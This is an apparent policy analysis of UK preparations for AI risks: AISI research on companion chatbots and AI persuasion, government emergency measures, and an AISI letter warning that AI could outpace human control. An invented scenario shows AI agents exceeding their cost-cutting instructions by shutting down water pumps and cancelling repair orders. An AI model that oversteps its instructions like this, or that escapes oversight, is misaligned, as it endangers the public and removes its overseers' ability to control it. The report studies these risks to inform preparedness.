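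In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, that gap had narrowed to 4 points, while the gap in attachment had widened. Averaged over the month, users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and their sadness rose faster than other users'. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

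A company that judged its chatbot by first impressions would choose a warm one, and a single-session test would not reveal the problem. The study is limited because the rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and because a month of short conversations with one model is less intense than heavy use. AISI saw a hint of the stronger effect when Character.AI, a companion service, went down. Posts in its online community jumped to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many users described anxiety or disrupted sleep, though people who post there are probably more attached than most.

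*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which AISI researchers compared AI with skilled human persuaders, involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 21p more than a control group, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7p more.

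Speed and volume seem to explain most of this. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared, although by then the debaters had also trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much participants changed their views, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. A platform could respond by limiting how much a chatbot sends, but a campaign that runs its own chatbot would have no reason to do so.

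When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. Lasting influence may therefore require repeated conversations, a question the researchers leave to future work.

A persuasive model does not necessarily leave the public misinformed. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, AISI found that 32% of chatbot users had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an accompanying experiment, people who researched political issues with AI learned about as much as those who used ordinary internet search, and neither group came to believe more misinformation. AISI notes that other studies have found more harm.

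### Measuring a country's capacity

Each of these studies covers one way of being harmed. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for assessing a whole country. One of its four authors works at AISI but wrote in a personal capacity. The method is taken from research on disasters and infrastructure, and assesses three things. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that expose a society to harm. Coping capacity is what helps it respond and recover straight after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers the policies that reduce risk over the longer term, including many of the measures that Bernardi and colleagues recommend.

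None of these can be observed directly, so an assessor chooses indicators that stand in for them. The paper suggests indicators for two kinds of attack.

| | Cyber attack | Chemical or biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of past attacks | Population health and density; presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; supply of security professionals; how widely software patches are installed | Emergency plans; trained responders; stockpiles of medical countermeasures |
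| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; secure design; security standards | Screening of orders for synthetic genetic material; sharing of threat information |

The assessor fills in the indicators from public statistics or questionnaires sent to officials and experts, then reports a score or a label such as "high readiness". A government could use the result to decide where to spend. A developer could strengthen a model's safeguards for a country with weak cyber defences, but not if anyone can download the model.

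Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia. They identified several areas for improvement, including medical stockpiles, chemical and biological preparedness training, and the cyber security workforce. They did not calculate an overall score. Much of the data was out of date, and they could not say whether Australia's resilience was good enough because they had no standard for adequate resilience and no results for other countries.

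Britain's experience of Covid-19 suggests a further difficulty, which is that indicators are better at identifying missing preparations than flawed ones. An assessor who asked in 2019 whether the country had a pandemic plan would have recorded that it did, although the plan was for influenza. The researchers also considered covering loss of control over AI, but left it out because nobody had yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it.

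### What the research shares with the Resilience Framework

Much of this resembles the Cabinet Office's thinking in the 2022 Resilience Framework and the plan that followed.

| Idea | Cabinet Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of risk | Publishes more of its classified risk assessment | Publishes studies of how people use AI and what it does to them |
| Vulnerability | Estimates who would suffer most in an emergency | Studies which groups and systems AI puts most at risk |
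| Cascading failure | Plans for one emergency setting off another | Asks how individual harms or interacting agents could cause a wider crisis |
| Prevention | Wants to act early because it costs less than recovery | Wants to address risks before they become severe harms |
| Whole of society | Asks businesses, charities and households to prepare | Develops mitigations for regulators, researchers and communities of users as well as AI companies |

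The Cabinet Office's approach and AISI's differ most in the last row. The Cabinet Office gives households things to do, whereas members of the public appear in AISI's research mostly as users at risk or study participants.

AISI does not mention the 2022 Framework in its grant call, its awards announcement, its introduction to the Societal Resilience Team or the societal resilience part of its research agenda. Gandhi and colleagues come closest to citing it in their paper, where they name the National Risk Register and the 2025 Resilience Action Plan among many examples of how institutions assess resilience. The link is therefore a shared vocabulary, and nothing in these documents suggests that AISI designed its research to carry out the Framework.

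### Evidence and defences

One objection is that grants and studies do not make anyone resilient. Banks do not have to act on what AISI finds about agents, and schools do not have to change how they deal with companion chatbots. Funding for the 20 systemic safety projects is at most £4 million, which is small even by AISI's standards. The Alignment Project, through which AISI and its partners fund research on making AI systems behave as intended, had reached £27 million by February 2026. Of the team's four tasks, testing mitigations would do the most to protect people directly, but it has produced the least so far.

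AISI would reply that defences need evidence first, and its own studies support this. In the persuasion experiments, coaching the human debaters did not significantly improve their results, while slowing the AI down removed its advantage. Without that evidence, a sensible official might have tried to train people to argue as well as AI does. Similarly, without the companionship trial, a regulator might have accepted a developer's first-day user ratings as reassurance.

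AISI expected its grant projects to take 12 months, by which time freely available models may have overtaken the best closed models from when the work began. Research on a specific harm will often describe AI that people no longer use, so the most useful findings are about people, such as how their attachment to AI grows or how poorly they spot false claims.

The case for waiting is also much weaker for the all-purpose defences that the Framework favours. For example, hospital managers do not need another trial to start planning how to run for several days without computers.

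## Preparing for AI incidents and wider disruption

On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government would prepare for AI emergencies by using advanced AI to find weaknesses in its own computer systems, setting up a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents, and considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Only the work on its own systems had moved beyond planning.

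### The October measures

| Measure | Who runs it | Budget and date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for government cyber defence | Government Cyber Unit | A share of £500 million in the 2026 Budget, with no separate figure; no end date | Two pilots done, "urgent extension" announced |
| Response to AI agent incidents | Cabinet Office, with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the culture department and AISI | None published | Plans in development |
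| Changes to the Bill | Ministers, in consultation with Parliament, experts and operators | None published | Bill in the House of Lords; one amendment promised, on a different point |

In the pilots, officials used AI to search departments' code for flaws. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that they found and dealt with 1,352 "potential" vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. The total does not show how many were serious, and a single vulnerability that the search missed could still let an intruder in.

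In late November a cyber attack forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, although investigations were continuing. He ordered an investigation into the cause, an expert-led review of the lessons for other departments and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

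The agent measure is much less advanced than the opening of Narayan's statement suggests. He began by promising to "establish a specialist capability", but later said only that the government was "developing our plans". The capability was also missing from the long list of AI measures Burnham announced on 30 November. It would have to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. The Cabinet Office argues that this needs new expertise because an incident involving agents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually handle. This is plausible, because an agent can take many actions before officials can hold a meeting, and a fault in one popular model can appear in hundreds of organisations on the same day.

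The Bill would tighten cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Operators would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines for breaking the rules. In October ministers said they were considering how the regime could also deal with loss of control over AI, and how operators could report near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was harmed. They have since promised an amendment, but it commits them only to review whether the rules should cover government services. The DWP is a government service, so as things stand the new regime would not cover another attack like November's.

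Narayan also confirmed that AISI was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had spent several weeks negotiating with AI companies and the US government to "retain" AISI's access to models before release. If Britain has to negotiate for access, it can also lose it, perhaps when a model is most worrying.

### Who is responsible for AI risk

Until July 2026, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Burnham abolished that department in his first week in office and divided its work (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reports on a September letter in which ministers gave more detail.

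| Department | Responsibilities for AI |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office, including the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | AISI, AI strategy, use of AI in the civil service, the AI Taskforce |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | AI growth, investment and infrastructure |
| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Cyber security policy, online safety, misinformation |
| Treasury, jointly with the Prime Minister's office | AI Economics Institute |

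The Cabinet Office therefore houses AISI and leads on AI strategy. Lord Vallance chairs the AI Taskforce, which reports to the Prime Minister. Narayan attends Cabinet and serves in both the Prime Minister's office and the business department. This arrangement is better for emergencies in one respect, because AISI's researchers now work in the same department as the officials who run COBR, which coordinates the government's response to crises.

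In another respect it is worse, because cyber security policy went to the culture department. Koopman pointed out that a department responsible for football, gambling and museums now oversees some of the country's core digital infrastructure. By September a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department, and some staff did not know where they would work. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described responsibility for technology as scattered and expert reaction as divided. The Cabinet Office says technology is not a separate sector, so each function belongs where it can have the most direct effect.

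That is a reasonable way to spread the use of AI, but an emergency needs one department to lead the response, and the government has not named a lead department for AI incidents. The science department's own AI risk register covered loss of control, but the July fact sheet does not list a new owner for that risk.

### AISI's letter and the Prime Minister's response

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They did not know how far it would go. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement.

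The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham added that self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes those words to the letter, but in the transcript they are Burnham's own comment.

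The directors also wrote, in a passage The Straits Times quotes, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. If the body that tests the safeguards cannot confirm that they will work, the government needs an emergency plan for when they fail.

Burnham's response was mostly about prevention. He said that humans must always keep control of AI systems and proposed four guardrails for international agreement:

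1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI under Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. At home, he created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also cited the £500 million in the Budget, which covers testing of frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. This is in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review.

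The approach is weakest if the companies do not cooperate. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs on the committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would accept the four principles. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to them directly and that some people in the industry were worried and thought intervention was needed. That may be true, but it only shows how those people felt in November, and a minister could not enforce it.

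The other difficulty is timing. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, but it is a large jump for one month. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thought that events could dramatically change the Prime Minister's timetable.

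### An illustrative incident

The following case is invented. Two English water companies use the same AI agents to schedule pumping and book repairs. A British supplier built the agents on an American company's model, and their instructions are to cut energy costs. One hot Saturday, the agents at one company begin shutting down pumps and cancelling engineers' orders to restart them. Water pressure falls across a city and two hospitals lose their supply. An hour later, the same thing begins at the second company.

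**Detection.** Staff in the first control room would see the pressure fall, but the gauge would not show whether the cause was a broken pump, an intruder or an AI agent. They would probably suspect a fault, then an attack, and call the NCSC. The Bill's 24-hour limit for reporting serious attacks would help little, because the second company needs the warning within the hour. It is also unclear whether the duty would apply without an attacker. No published arrangement sets out when operators should report an agent that has exceeded its instructions, or makes anyone responsible for spotting that two reports have the same cause. AISI shares what it learns with departments to help them manage AI risks to critical infrastructure, according to a ministerial answer of 27 March 2026, but this is research rather than monitoring of live systems. The closest thing to a national record of near misses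 is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's collection of cases in which chatbots misbehaved.

**The lead department.** On Saturday afternoon, the incident would look like a water problem. The environment department is responsible for water supply, so it would lead on restoring it, while the health department looked after the hospitals. Neither could explain why the agents were misbehaving or say who else used them. AISI might be able to, and the culture department is responsible for cyber policy. The 2025 Resilience Action Plan gives the Cabinet Office a leadership role in a "whole-of-system" crisis, which this might become, but no published arrangement names a lead department for an incident caused by an AI agent.

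The emergency services, councils and the water company would respond first, through their Local Resilience Forum, by handing out bottled water and moving patients. The Cabinet Office normally activates COBR when an emergency is too serious or complex for one department to coordinate. There is no published threshold for when an AI incident meets this test. The second company's call would be the sensible trigger here, because it is the first sign of a shared cause. Officials who waited for severe damage in the first city would lose the hours in which other operators could still disconnect their agents.

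Part 1 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires water companies to cooperate and share information with other responders, but AI developers have no such duty. Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to water supplies. The need must be urgent, existing law must be insufficient or too slow, and the regulations must be proportionate. They can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including requisitioning property, but they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days in any case. Ministers could probably have the agents disconnected without emergency regulations, because the Water Industry Act 1991 already lets them give directions to water companies in a civil emergency. They might need emergency regulations if the British supplier refused to shut the product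 down for every customer.

The government would want the American developer to cut off the product's access to the model, keep the records of what the agents did, identify other British operators at risk and help establish whether the fault lay in the model or in the supplier's instructions. A willing developer could cut off access within minutes. But no published arrangement obliges it to do any of these things or sets out whom officials should ring on a Saturday, and the 2004 Act gives ministers little practical power over a company with no staff or property in Britain. If the supplier had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer could not switch it off.

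Informal contacts would therefore matter a great deal. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper, examines how a crisis could lead countries to coordinate on AI. It draws a lesson from WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware attack that disrupted NHS hospitals, when technical experts in different countries could talk to one another outside normal diplomacy. The NCSC was central to the British response. AISI has useful contacts of this kind with developers and other governments, but they developed through research and testing, and nobody has said publicly that they will work as an emergency channel.

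The government reviews the 2004 Act every five years and last did so in 2022, so the review due in 2027 is an obvious place to close some of these gaps. The Resilience Action Plan has already left to that review the question of quick intervention in companies, a question that applies well to the AI supplier in this case. The review could not by itself solve the problem of a developer overseas, so Burnham's second guardrail, on reporting incidents quickly, would be worth having even if the G20 agreed on nothing else.

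### Jobs and trust in information

Harm that builds up over years needs ordinary policy rather than emergency measures. Emergency regulations expire after 30 days, so they cannot help someone whose occupation is disappearing, and a gradual decline has no single moment at which COBR should meet. So far, the government has mostly made promises and reorganised departments.

On jobs, Narayan (2026) said in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that he could not promise to stop change but that the government would "never leave working people to bear the cost". He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when early laws to protect child workers achieved little because nobody could enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four to cover thousands of mills. Narayan called this a modest beginning that established an important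 principle.

The comparison is a good one, but the government can also be judged by it. AISI, with more than 100 technical specialists, is a fair equivalent of the inspectorate for dangerous models. The AI Economics Institute and the Future of Work Unit can help ministers see what is happening to employment. Neither body in itself gives someone who has lost work a wage, a training place or a right, and Narayan did not attach a specific scheme or sum to his promise.

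Support for people who lose their jobs to AI depends on whether the DWP can keep its systems running, as well as on how generous benefits are. Most of these people would turn to the department for benefits, and in November attackers, probably using AI, took some of its services offline. If job losses rose quickly, the department would need to pay more people through systems that other uses of AI were making harder to protect.

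Ministers have done more about information, but mainly to address particular harms. The culture department now holds the powers over both online safety and false and misleading information. Narayan also cited a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and plans to ban under-16s from social media. These measures protect people from abuse but do little to help an adult who can no longer tell which pictures of a riot are real.

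That uncertainty becomes an emergency problem immediately after a crisis. The Turing researchers who called for an AI crisis response strategy included the Southport murders of July 2024 among their cases. According to Horton, they interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident to see how false claims develop as it unfolds. They found that people use AI tools to create, select and amplify harmful material after a crisis, which makes misleading accounts more persuasive and spreads them further. The October measures deal with incidents that agents cause, so they do not provide the strategy the researchers asked for. Putting the relevant powers in one department should make that strategy easier to write.

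On 2 December Narayan suggested that people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyber attacks, as Barker reported. This is sensible and cheap for most people, like keeping a torch and bottled water at home. In October he had argued for a whole-society approach to AI risks, which is close to the language of the 2022 Resilience Framework. His written statement to Parliament cited neither the Framework nor the 2025 Action Plan, so on this evidence the connection is a shared idea rather than a stated policy link.
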